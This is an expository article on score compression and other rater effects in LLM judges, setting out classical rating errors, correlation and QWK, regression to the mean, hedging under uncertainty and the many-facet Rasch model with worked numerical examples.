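# Score compression in language model judges and what rater-effect models reveal about it

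## LLM judges and the rating errors known from human raters

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts, often the outputs of other language models but also student essays, by following instructions in its prompt. A judge needs no human annotators, so a developer can use it to score a very large set of answers, and it can also give a written rationale for each score. However, the scores often fill only part of the scale. On a ten-point scale, for example, a judge may give almost every answer a 7 or an 8. People who grade essays or appraise employees have similar habits, which psychologists have been naming and measuring since the 1920s. Researchers now apply the same terms and statistics to language models, though some old disagreements about what the terms mean remain.

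### What a judge reads and returns

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the task as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate texts and returns a result R. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single response on its own. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two responses or, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, sometimes declares a tie. With more candidates, the judge returns a ranking or a shortlist. The prompt includes the criteria, often as a rubric that describes work at each score level.

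Here is a short pointwise prompt for essays. It follows the layout in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where the judge writes its reasoning first and the score last:

> Rate the essay below from 1 to 5 for the strength of its argument. Give a 1 for no clear claim, a 3 for a clear claim with thin support, and a 5 for a clear claim with good evidence and a reply to the main objection. Explain your reasoning briefly, then finish with the word "Score" and a number.

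The essay comes after the instructions in the prompt. For a middling essay, the judge might write: "Reasoning: The essay makes a clear case for a later school start, but it rests on one survey and ignores working parents. Score: 3". Code then extracts the 3, and later steps usually use only that number. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the scale. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that asking for a score is intuitive, but that the nature and range of the score need more thought.

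Developers use judges' scores mainly for evaluation, training, and selection. In evaluation, someone averages a judge's scores over many prompts to compare models, or takes a single score as a student's grade. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that responses with high rewards become more likely, and the reward can come directly from a judge. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = LM(x, y), where the reward r is the score the judge gives to response y for instruction x. In the version of selection that Landesberg (2026) studied in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge scores several candidate responses to one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

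These uses require different properties of a score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with tasks that need calibrated absolute judgments, such as grading against a rubric. In grading, a 3 has to mean the same thing for every student. In best-of-n selection, only the order of the candidates for one prompt matters, so a judge that scored them all one point too high would still pick the same winner, as long as the scale had room for the higher scores.

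A reward model, which does a related job, learns a scoring function from recorded preferences. Its training data therefore fix its criteria, and it usually gives no explanation. A prompted judge can take new criteria with every prompt, but according to *JudgeStealer*, its output may also shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness of sampling.

### Halo, leniency, central tendency and restricted range

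*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), a review of how psychologists assess the quality of ratings, names Edward Thorndike's 1920 work as one of the first landmarks. Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater thinks of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and the ratings of supposedly separate qualities then correlate more strongly than they should.

Halo is an obvious worry when a judge returns several sub-scores in one reply. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them score 1,400 essays in English. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained among a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality. A first comparison, in which judges and trained human raters used different scoring schemes, found at least as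 much halo in the judges as in the humans. When both used the same scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the halo. Judges therefore do show halo, but there is no good evidence that they show more of it than people do.

The other classical errors can occur on a single score. In 1922 Kingsbury described raters who mark high or low throughout and raters who fear making distinctions, but he did not quantify either tendency. Kneeland coined "lenient" in 1929 for people whose ratings lie well above the midpoint of the scale, and Ford added "severe" in 1931 for those who keep to the low end. Two modern terms developed from Kingsbury's description of raters who fear making distinctions. Central tendency is overuse of the middle categories, so that weak work scores too high and strong work too low. Restricted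 range is the use of only part of the scale, whether high, middle or low.

Later catalogues list more effects. In *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, the first half of a guide completed in 2004, Myford and Wolfe (2003) cover leniency and severity, central tendency and halo. They add randomness and differential severity, where a rater is harsh on some groups or tasks and easy on others. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) arranges the common effects as continua, which gives central tendency an opposite, extremism, where a rater overuses the ends of the scale.

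In an invented example of the single-score errors, four raters mark the same ten essays from 1 to 5, with half points allowed. The accurate rater gives every essay the score it deserves, and no essay deserves a 5. The lenient rater adds one point to each of those scores. The central rater halves each score's distance from the midpoint, 3. The range-restricted rater also halves the differences between essays but keeps every score between 3.5 and 5.

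| Essay | Accurate | Lenient | Central | Range-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| G | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| I | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| J | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

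(The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the root of the average squared distance from the mean.)

### Where the definitions conflict

Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three journals between 1975 and 1977 and found several definitions of leniency. Some articles defined it as rating people higher than their true performance warrants, but nobody can observe true performance. Others followed Kneeland and defined it as a mean rating above the midpoint of the scale. This presupposes an average workforce, which employers spend money on selection and training to avoid. More recent authors tend to compare raters with each other. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, call a rater severe if they score consistently lower than other raters. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, accepts either a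 group of raters or a set of benchmark scores as the standard.

The choice of reference point can change whether a rater counts as severe or lenient. The accurate rater in the table is neither when compared with the true scores, but is severe by half a point against the midpoint and by three quarters of a point against the average of the four raters (3.25). The central rater is a quarter of a point lenient against the true scores, a quarter of a point severe against the midpoint and half a point severe against the four-rater average. Anyone who calls an LLM judge lenient because it averages 8 out of 10 is comparing it with the midpoint, but the responses may simply have been good.

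The definitions of central tendency and restricted range are also muddled. The textbook definition that Saal and colleagues quote has raters clustering around the "middle" or the mean of the scale, which differ whenever the mean is off-centre. They proposed keeping "central tendency" for clustering around the midpoint and using "restriction of range" for clustering anywhere. Central tendency then always implies restricted range, but not vice versa. In the table, the central and the range-restricted rater have the same standard deviation, 0.51, and only their means distinguish them.

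The terms were still used inconsistently after the proposal. Eckes calls central tendency a special case of restricted range, but in the same sentence says that restricted range occurs at a non-central location, which would exclude central tendency. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) groups both as failures to use the full range of scores. The 1980 wording is more useful for LLM judges, because a judge that gives mostly 7s and 8s out of 10 has a restricted range without favouring the middle.

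Researchers also use different statistics to measure the same rating error. One common sign of leniency is a mean rating far from the midpoint of the scale, and one sign of central tendency is a mean close to it, so ratings that do well on one check tend to do badly on the other. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on graphic rating scales and mixed standard scales. The mixed standard scales did better when the researchers used the mean to measure leniency, and the graphic scales did better when they used it to measure central tendency. The leniency result reversed when they used skewness, meaning how lopsided the distribution of ratings was, instead of the mean.

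More spread is also not clearly better. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, lists a wide spread among the merits of a rating method, since without it nobody can distinguish the abilities of different workers. But it adds that a greater spread brings a greater gross error in any single rating.

### Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa

Most studies of LLM judges skip these distinctions. They report a single measure of how well the judge's scores agree with reference scores from humans or another source, usually a correlation or quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

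Correlation measures how well two sets of scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. To compute it, one subtracts each rater's mean from that rater's scores, divides by that rater's standard deviation, multiplies the two raters' results for each essay, and averages the products. The first two steps remove each rater's level and spread, so adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation. For essay A, the accurate rater's score of 1 is 1.5 below a mean of 2.5, or 1.46 standard deviations. The central rater's score of 2 is only 0.75 below a mean of 2.75, but that rater's standard deviation is half as large, so the score is also 1.46 standard deviations below the mean. The same is true of the lenient and range-restricted raters' scores, and the four raters' results match on the other nine essays too. Each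 of the three flawed raters therefore has a correlation of 1.00 with the accurate one.

Because the table allows half points, the central rater's scores are an exact compression of the accurate rater's. If the central rater could give only whole numbers and rounded halves up, essays C to H would all get a 3, although they are of two different qualities. The correlation with the accurate rater would fall by only 0.07, to 0.93.

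Sunkavalli's data show the same effect on a large scale. On the ENEM essays, the harshest and most generous of the 12 judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000, a gap that could decide whether a student near a pass mark passes. All 12 judges nevertheless had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56.

QWK does respond to level and spread. It takes the gap between the two raters' scores for each essay, squares it and averages the squares, so that a two-point disagreement costs four times as much as a one-point disagreement. It then divides by the average squared gap that would arise if someone paired the two raters' scores at random, and subtracts the result from 1:

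QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The lenient rater's scores always differ from the accurate rater's by one point, so the mean squared difference is 1. Pairing their scores at random would give an expected value of 3.1, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.1, or 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.76 for the central rater and 0.24 for the range-restricted one.

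A common rule of thumb, which Jiao and colleagues also apply, is that automated scoring should reach a QWK of at least 0.7. The central rater meets this threshold even though it halves every difference between essays. The lenient rater falls short, although subtracting one point from each of its scores would make them perfect. Shifted scores, compressed scores, and disagreement about which essays are better all affect QWK, so the QWK value alone doesn't show which of them is present.

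The human scores used as a reference for judges also contain errors. Jiao and colleagues had two certified human raters and ten language models, from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1, score 120 short texts by 30 American students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. For overall scores, the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the two humans reached 0.7 on only one of the four writing tasks and was between 0.57 and 0.68 on the other three. QWK between a model and either human ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each task had only 30 texts, but a model can hardly be considered a failure for reaching a QWK of 0.6 with a human rater when a second human rater does no better.

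High agreement does not prove accuracy either, as Eckes points out about human raters. Two central raters who gave identical scores would have a QWK of 1.00, but both would be wrong about the weakest and the strongest essays. In *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, Winsteps therefore asks users to decide what kind of agreement they want and gives statistics for each: percentage agreement for identical scores, correlations for the same ordering, and separate tests for equal severity. The severity tests come from the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together.

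## What score compression is and what can be mistaken for it

A judge can agree well with a reference and still compress the differences between good and bad work, as the central rater in the earlier example did. Measuring compression requires checking how much the score rises when quality rises. A narrow range of scores is weak evidence of compression because it can have several other causes, some of them unrelated to the judge.

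### The slope of score on quality

Suppose we knew the true quality of every essay on the judge's own scale. We could then fit a straight line by least squares to predict the judge's scores from true quality. The line's slope, β, is the average rise in score for each extra point of quality. Score compression is a slope below 1. At β = 0.5, essays that differ by two points in quality differ by only one point in score, on average. A slope above 1 means the judge exaggerates differences. In the earlier table, the lenient rater has a slope of 1, and the central and range-restricted raters both have slopes of 0.5.

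Nobody can observe true quality, so researchers regress the judge's scores on a reference score instead. The slope they obtain is

b = r × SD(judge) / SD(reference)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores and SD is the standard deviation. A low b can therefore come from a narrow spread, a poor correlation or both. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) tested how well two models predict the ratings that human participants give to videos. Qwen's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for the humans, and a correlation of 0.24 with the human ratings, which gives b = 0.14. With the same narrow spread and a perfect correlation, b would have been 0.57. Most of the shortfall thus comes from Qwen's poor ordering, although the paper describes its main problem as central tendency.

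A judge can also compress scores without reducing their standard deviation. Suppose a judge halves every difference between the ten essays in the earlier table and then adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.88. Its scores have a standard deviation of 1.02, the same as the accurate rater's, but its slope is still 0.5.

A single slope is also only an average over the scale. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) simulates a judge on a 1-to-5 scale and describes it as compressing because its formula multiplies quality by 0.85. But the formula also contains a curved term that is steepest at the midpoint. Leaving aside random error and a bonus for wordy answers, a rise in quality from 2.5 to 3.5 lifts the score by 1.19 points, and a rise from 1 to 5 lifts it by 4.16, so the judge does not compress the scale as a whole.

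The definition also assumes that every step on the scale covers the same amount of quality. Human ratings often violate this assumption. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* found that averaging ordinal ratings had distorted the results of a norming study. A slope in raw points is still easy to interpret, but some of the apparent compression may come from uneven steps. Rasch models estimate the thresholds between categories, so they can separate compression from the effect of uneven steps.

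### Six sources of narrow scores

The table shows six invented judges. Five of them score a large batch of essays with equal numbers at true qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so true quality has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 2. The judge in the "similar work" row scores a different batch, with true qualities of 2.5, 3, 3, 3 and 3.5.

| Source of narrowness | Average scores, from weakest to strongest work | SD of scores | Correlation with true quality | Slope on true quality |
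|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central tendency | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pile-up at the top | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Few distinct values | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 4.5 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Noisy judge that hedges | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Similar work | 2.5, 3, 3, 3, 3.5 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy reference | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Central tendency and a pile-up at the top give the same slope in this example, and only a plot distinguishes them. The central judge halves every difference, so doubling each score's distance from 3 would restore the original differences. The judge that piles up scores adds two points to each quality level and caps the result at 5. This preserves the difference between qualities 1 and 3 but erases the difference between 3 and 5, which rescaling cannot recover.

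The judge that uses few distinct values hardly compresses scores. It groups neighbouring quality levels and gives each group its average, so the slope is still 0.90 but many scores are tied. Ties cause a different kind of harm when the scores serve as training rewards.

The hedging judge forms an uncertain impression of each essay and moves its score toward the middle to be safe. Its average scores match the central judge's, but two essays of the same quality can end up 1.4 points apart. Scoring the same essays several times may not tell the two judges apart, because much of the variation between repeats may have little to do with uncertainty about quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to differences between repeats. Sunkavalli found that the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly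 a model picks its words, produced 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Repeats also can't expose a misreading that a judge makes every time.

Score compression is easiest to confuse with accurate grading when the graded work is similar in quality. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, asked Gemini to grade 246 articles and reported "poor discrimination". All the articles came from three top journals in one field, whose reviewers had already rejected the weaker submissions. Gemini may well be bad at telling papers apart, but a good grader would also have given these papers similar grades.

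Reliability coefficients can mislead in the same way. They divide the variance in quality by the sum of that variance and the error variance. A judge with an error variance of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.80 on the varied essays in the table and 0.17 on the similar ones, even though the judge has not changed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises an earlier paper on these grounds for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge.

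The last row of the table contains a perfect judge. It appears there because an unreliable reference can make even this judge look compressed.

### Regression to the mean

Let a human rater's score be R = Q + e, where Q is true quality and e is an error unrelated to it. The reliability of R is the share of its variance that comes from Q. A perfect judge gives every essay the score S = Q. The slope of S on R is their covariance divided by the variance of R, and since e is unrelated to Q, the covariance is simply the variance of Q:

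b = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e)) = reliability of R

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.6, the perfect judge shows a slope of 0.6.

This happens because the essays a human rated 5 include some that the human overrated. With a mean of 3 and a reliability of 0.6, essays rated 5 have an average true quality of 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2, and essays rated 1 have an average true quality of 1.8. Because of this regression to the mean, a perfect judge seems to score the best essays 0.8 points too low and the worst 0.8 points too high. If the judge also compresses its scores, the two effects multiply, so a judge with a slope of 0.5 against true quality shows a slope of 0.3 against the human ratings. If the reliability is known, dividing the observed slope by it corrects for regression to the mean.

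Many reports of compression rely on this kind of grouping. On the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human score in the weakest fifth and 216 points below it in the strongest fifth. As Sunkavalli says, errors in the human scores would inflate both figures, and the ENEM data contain no second human rating for correcting them.

If each essay has two independent human ratings, the essays can be grouped by the first rater's score and the judge compared with the second rater. The second rater's errors didn't affect the grouping, so they average out within each group. Essays that the first rater scored 5 average 4.2 from both the second rater and a perfect judge, and the false gap disappears. A judge with a true slope of 0.5 gives these essays an average of 3.6, and gives the essays that the first rater scored 1 an average of 2.4. Between the two groups, the judge's average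 rises by 1.2 points and the second rater's by 2.4, and dividing 1.2 by 2.4 recovers the slope of 0.5. Sunkavalli applied this check to four sets of English essays, using the slope between the two human raters as a placebo, and still found compression in two of them.

The check works only if the two raters make unrelated errors. If both avoid the ends of the scale, their compressed scores look correct and an accurate judge appears to exaggerate. Something similar may explain a result in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026). An LLM judge and one human scored code that a decompiler had reconstructed from a compiled program, before and after a language model cleaned it up. Their rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.77), but the judge's scores showed a gap between the two versions 2.8 times as large as the human's. The study could not determine which of them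 was wrong, because neither had been checked against anything else.

A looser correction is possible when a dataset gives only the average of two ratings as the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five automatic judges (three LLM judges and two versions of a classifier) with trained raters on 258 essays by learners of English. The judges' slopes against the rounded average of two ratings ran from 0.29 to 0.44, while regressing one human's ratings on the other's gave 0.50. This comparison understates how much more the judges compress than people do because, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, an average of two ratings contains less error than a single rating. If the raters' errors are independent and a single rating has a reliability of 0.50, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67. A perfect judge would then show a slope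 of 0.67, and the five judges' true slopes would be roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so noise in the reference accounts for only part of the apparent compression on these essays.

### Why an uncertain judge might compress on purpose

Psychologists knew about compression in human perception before they had a name for it in ratings. According to *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing*, Hollingworth described in 1910 how people reproducing a length of time drift toward the average, making long intervals too short and short ones too long. In 2000 Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea argued that this bias makes people more accurate. Their participants judged the fatness of drawn fish, the greyness of squares and the length of lines, and their model treats each judgment as a weighted average of an imperfect memory of the item and the mean of its category.

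The argument carries over directly to essays. A rater's impression of an essay is its quality plus noise. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the score with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average quality of all the essays in the batch that could have left the same impression:

score = λ × impression + (1 − λ) × mean quality

λ = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

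When scores are averaged over many essays of the same quality, the noise cancels out, and λ is the slope of score on quality. λ has the same form as the reliability formula above, except that the noise is now in the judge instead of the reference. Noise alone would not lower the judge's slope, since a judge that reported its raw impressions would have a slope of 1 and a wide spread of scores.

The hedging judge in the table has a quality variance of 2 and a noise variance of 2, so λ is 0.5. Reporting raw impressions would give it a mean squared error of 2, and hedging cuts that to 1. Hedging reduces the error even for the best essays. An essay of quality 5 gets a 4 on average, and its mean squared error is 1.5 (1 from the bias and 0.5 from the remaining noise), compared with 2 for raw impressions.

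Experiments on perception support several of the predictions. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues showed 300 people arrays of dots for either a tenth of a second or two seconds and asked how many dots there were. With the longer view, the answers followed the true number more closely and were pulled less toward the average for that block of trials. *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* varied the noise and the range of time intervals, and both changed the strength of central tendency. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* applies the same weighting to judgments of body size on a scale from 1 to 7, a task close to rating essays. Douven (2018) made a related argument about the Likert scales used in questionnaires. As *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied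 by reduced musicality ratings* describes it, an extreme answer needs strong evidence, so a person with weak evidence can reasonably choose a middle category.

Whether this justifies score compression in an LLM judge depends on what the judge knows about the batch and how its scores are used. The formula needs the correct mean and variance, and people may not learn these well enough. Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated the line-length experiment with 41 participants and analysed 7,751 single judgments instead of averages. The judgments leaned toward the most recent lines rather than the running mean, and Duffy and Smith found no sign that participants had learned the distribution. Averaged data, like those in the original study, cannot be used to distinguish a pull toward recent lines from a pull toward the mean.

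An LLM judge that scores one response per prompt has even less information, because it sees no other responses from the batch. Its expectations have to come from training or from the prompt, and it may not use what the prompt says. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin, and instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. Showing the models many example flips worked better than stating the coin's bias.

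A hedging judge is less accurate when it expects the wrong mean. If it expects a mean of 3 and the batch has a mean of 4, its scores are half a point too low on average and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.25. That is still better than reporting raw impressions, but the judge looks severe as well as compressed. The direction of the pull is therefore a test of whether a judge is hedging correctly. Correct hedging moves scores toward the average quality of the work, whereas the earlier studies that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites report a pull toward the centre of the scale, which is the wrong target when most of the work is good.

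Xiang and colleagues show that the score that minimizes squared error also minimizes absolute error, as long as the distributions are normal. Other goals change which score is best. Suppose a scholarship goes to every essay that scores at least 4.5, and the committee mainly wants to avoid missing excellent work. With normal noise, an essay of quality 5 has a 64% chance of reaching 4.5 if the judge reports raw impressions and a 24% chance if it hedges. Hedging also cuts the chance for an essay of quality 4 from 36% to 8%, so a committee more concerned about rewarding weaker essays would prefer it.

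The defence is weakest in considering only one case at a time, since developers often average or compare scores. If one model's answers have a mean quality of 3 and another's have a mean quality of 4, a judge that hedges by moving each score halfway toward 3 gives them averages of 3 and 3.5, however many answers it scores. Raw impressions would work better here because their noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard error of only 0.1 over 200 answers. A panel of hedging judges has the same problem. If five of them with independent noise scored an essay of quality 5, each would give it an average of 4, so the panel's average would also be 4, although their pooled impressions would justify a score of 4.67.

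Pass/fail judging compresses averages in the same way, without any hedging. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge is expected to pass 0.3 + 0.6θ of its answers. A model with 50% accuracy appears to have 60%, and one with 90% accuracy appears to have 84%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 24 points.

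Hedging can even reverse the order of two responses when one is harder to judge. If the prior mean is 3 and the quality variance is 2, a hard-to-judge response with quality 5 and noise variance 6 gets an average score of 3.5. A clear response with quality 4 and noise variance 0.5 gets an average of 3.8. Each score is the best available estimate of that response's quality, but a system that keeps the higher-scoring response will tend to keep the worse one.

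### Do rating errors mean inaccurate ratings?

Personnel psychologists object more broadly to reading much into narrow ratings. In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) combined 10 studies with 1,096 raters or ratings in total and correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, and they advised against using the error measures as indirect signs of accuracy.

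Such studies need true scores, and Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977) shows how researchers get them. Borman videotaped people performing two jobs and had 14 experts rate each performer carefully. The experts agreed closely (median intraclass correlation .97), so their average ratings could stand in for true scores when other raters watched the tapes.

One could reply that noisy measures hid a real relation between error and accuracy. Murphy and Balzer anticipated this. Even after correcting for unreliability and restricted range, they put the 90th percentile of the correlations at .11. A better reply is that the usual sign of range restriction, as Saal and colleagues found in their review, is a small standard deviation of the ratings, and that number takes no account of how much the people rated really differed. The slope does, and it enters directly into accuracy:

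mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (1 − β)² × Var(quality) + leftover noise

A slope further below 1 means less accurate scores when everything else is equal, which it seldom is. Among the invented judges, the central one has a mean squared error of 0.5, the hedging one 1.0, and the one that piles up scores at the top 2.6. A judge that reports raw impressions has a perfect slope but an error of 2.0. In order of increasing standard deviation, from 0.71 to 2.00, the four judges' errors are 0.5, 2.6, 1.0 and 2.0, so you can't tell from the spread of the scores which judge is most accurate. I would expect a mixture of such raters to produce a correlation near zero, like Murphy and Balzer's.

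There is also some evidence that reducing a rating error can help. Saal and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which Borman trained raters to avoid halo, and the ratings seemed to become more accurate, although the raters agreed with each other less. So the 1989 finding is a good reason not to judge an LLM by a histogram of its scores, but it does not apply to a slope measured against a reference and corrected for the reference's errors.

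## Leniency and severity, and the many-facet Rasch model that measures them

If a judge gives an essay a 4, the essay may be good or the judge may be generous. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the judge separately, using the same scores. It also shows that generosity can compress scores even when the judge is willing to use the whole scale.

### From right and wrong answers to rating scales

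The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960, for test questions that people answer correctly or incorrectly. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* writes it as

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the probability of a correct answer and log is the natural logarithm. P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, and its logarithm is in logits. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra logit of ability raises the chance to 73%, but going from 4 to 5 logits above the difficulty raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Equal steps in ability make less and less difference as success becomes nearly certain, and rating scales flatten in the same way near the top score.

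A scale from 1 to 5 needs more than one comparison. David Andrich's 1978 extension compares each score with the one just below it: 2 with 1, 3 with 2, and so on. In 1989 John Michael Linacre added a term for the rater, which gave the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that a judge gives score k, and every term on the right is in logits. Higher quality makes high scores more likely, while higher values of the other three terms make them less likely. The model includes criterion difficulty because judges tend to give lower scores on some criteria, such as grammar, than on others. The threshold for score k is the value of quality minus severity and difficulty at which k and k − 1 are equally likely. In the basic model all judges share one set of thresholds, but other versions give each judge its own.

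A "facet" is any part of the situation that systematically affects scores, so an analyst can add more terms, such as one for the essay topic.

### How leniency compresses scores

For example, a scale from 1 to 5 might have thresholds at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2 logits. If the criterion has a difficulty of 0, the judge is neutral, with a severity of 0, and the work has a quality of 0, then the log-odds of a 2 against a 1 are 0 − (−2) = 2, so a 2 is e² = 7.39 times as likely as a 1. The log-odds of a 3 against a 2 are 0.7, so a 3 is about twice as likely as a 2 and 14.88 times as likely as a 1. A 4 is 7.39 times as likely as a 1, and a 5 is exactly as likely as a 1.

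These weights (1, 7.39, 14.88, 7.39 and 1) add up to 31.66. Dividing each weight by the total gives category probabilities of 3%, 23%, 47%, 23% and 3%. The expected score, which is the average of the five possible scores weighted by these probabilities, is 3.00.

A judge that is lenient by 3 logits has a severity of −3. The model subtracts severity, so this adds 3 to the log-odds at every threshold, as if the work were 3 logits better.

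| Judge | Quality of work | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 3% | 23% | 47% | 23% | 3% | 3.00 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 44% | 16% | 3.71 |
| Lenient by 3 logits | 0 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 26% | 71% | 4.68 |
| Lenient by 3 logits | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% | 4.87 |

The neutral judge scores the two works 0.71 points apart, and the lenient judge scores them only 0.19 points apart. Both judges have the same thresholds, and the works differ by 1 logit for both. The lenient judge's scores are compressed because the scale ends at 5.

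If each judge scores both works once, the neutral judge scores the better work higher 57% of the time and ties them 28% of the time. The lenient judge scores the better work higher 26% of the time and ties them 66% of the time. The lenient judge's scores still carry some information about which work is better, because the better work gets a 5 more often. But for the work of quality 0, an analyst would need about 2.6 times as many ratings from the lenient judge as from the neutral judge to estimate its quality equally well.

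Leniency can also spread scores out when the work is weak. For works at −3 and −2 logits, the lenient judge's expected scores are 3.00 and 3.71, a gap of 0.71, while the neutral judge's are 1.32 and 1.70, a gap of 0.38. Similarly, a harsh judge spreads out scores for excellent work more than a neutral judge does. Whether severity or leniency compresses scores therefore depends on where the work lies on the scale.

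The lenient rater in the first table of ten essays added one point to every score, but here 3 logits of leniency add 1.68 points to the work of quality 0 and 1.17 to the work of quality 1. Subtracting a constant from the scores would therefore not restore the original gap.

### Estimating severity

Software fits the model by adjusting the estimates until each judge's expected total equals its actual total, and does the same for each work and criterion. According to Winsteps, these totals are sufficient statistics, meaning they contain all the information in the ratings about severity, quality and difficulty. In the example, a judge that averages 4.68 on works of quality 0 gets a severity of −3. A judge that gives only 5s has no finite estimate, because the expected score approaches 5 but never reaches it.

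The estimates are comparable only if the judges' ratings overlap. Suppose one judge scores essays 1 to 50 and averages 4, and another scores essays 51 to 100 and averages 3. The second judge may be harsher, or those essays may be worse, and no model can separate the two explanations using these scores alone. The overlap can be indirect, through essays that each judge shares with a third. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a tutorial by Eckes, uses the example of an exam in German as a foreign language in which 18 trained raters marked essays by 307 candidates. Two raters marked each essay, and one rater also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' sets, which linked all 18.

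Overlap is easy to arrange with LLM judges because every judge can score every text. Sunkavalli had every judge score each Portuguese ENEM essay three times, and the entire study, including the English essays, cost about $460 in computing fees. With such complete data, the model's severity ranking of the judges matched the ranking by their plain averages. Sunkavalli treats this match as a check on the model, but the check is weak because the model estimates each judge's severity from that judge's total score. The model is more useful here for showing whether a judge's scores follow a consistent pattern.

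The data determine only differences in severity between judges. If an analyst added 1 to the quality of every work and to the severity of every judge, the predicted scores would stay the same, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Jiao and colleagues set the average severity of their 12 raters to zero, and Sunkavalli set the severity of the human reference scores to zero. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, anchored the scale by fixing the scores of the texts and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from human ratings, and then estimated the severity of language models on that scale.

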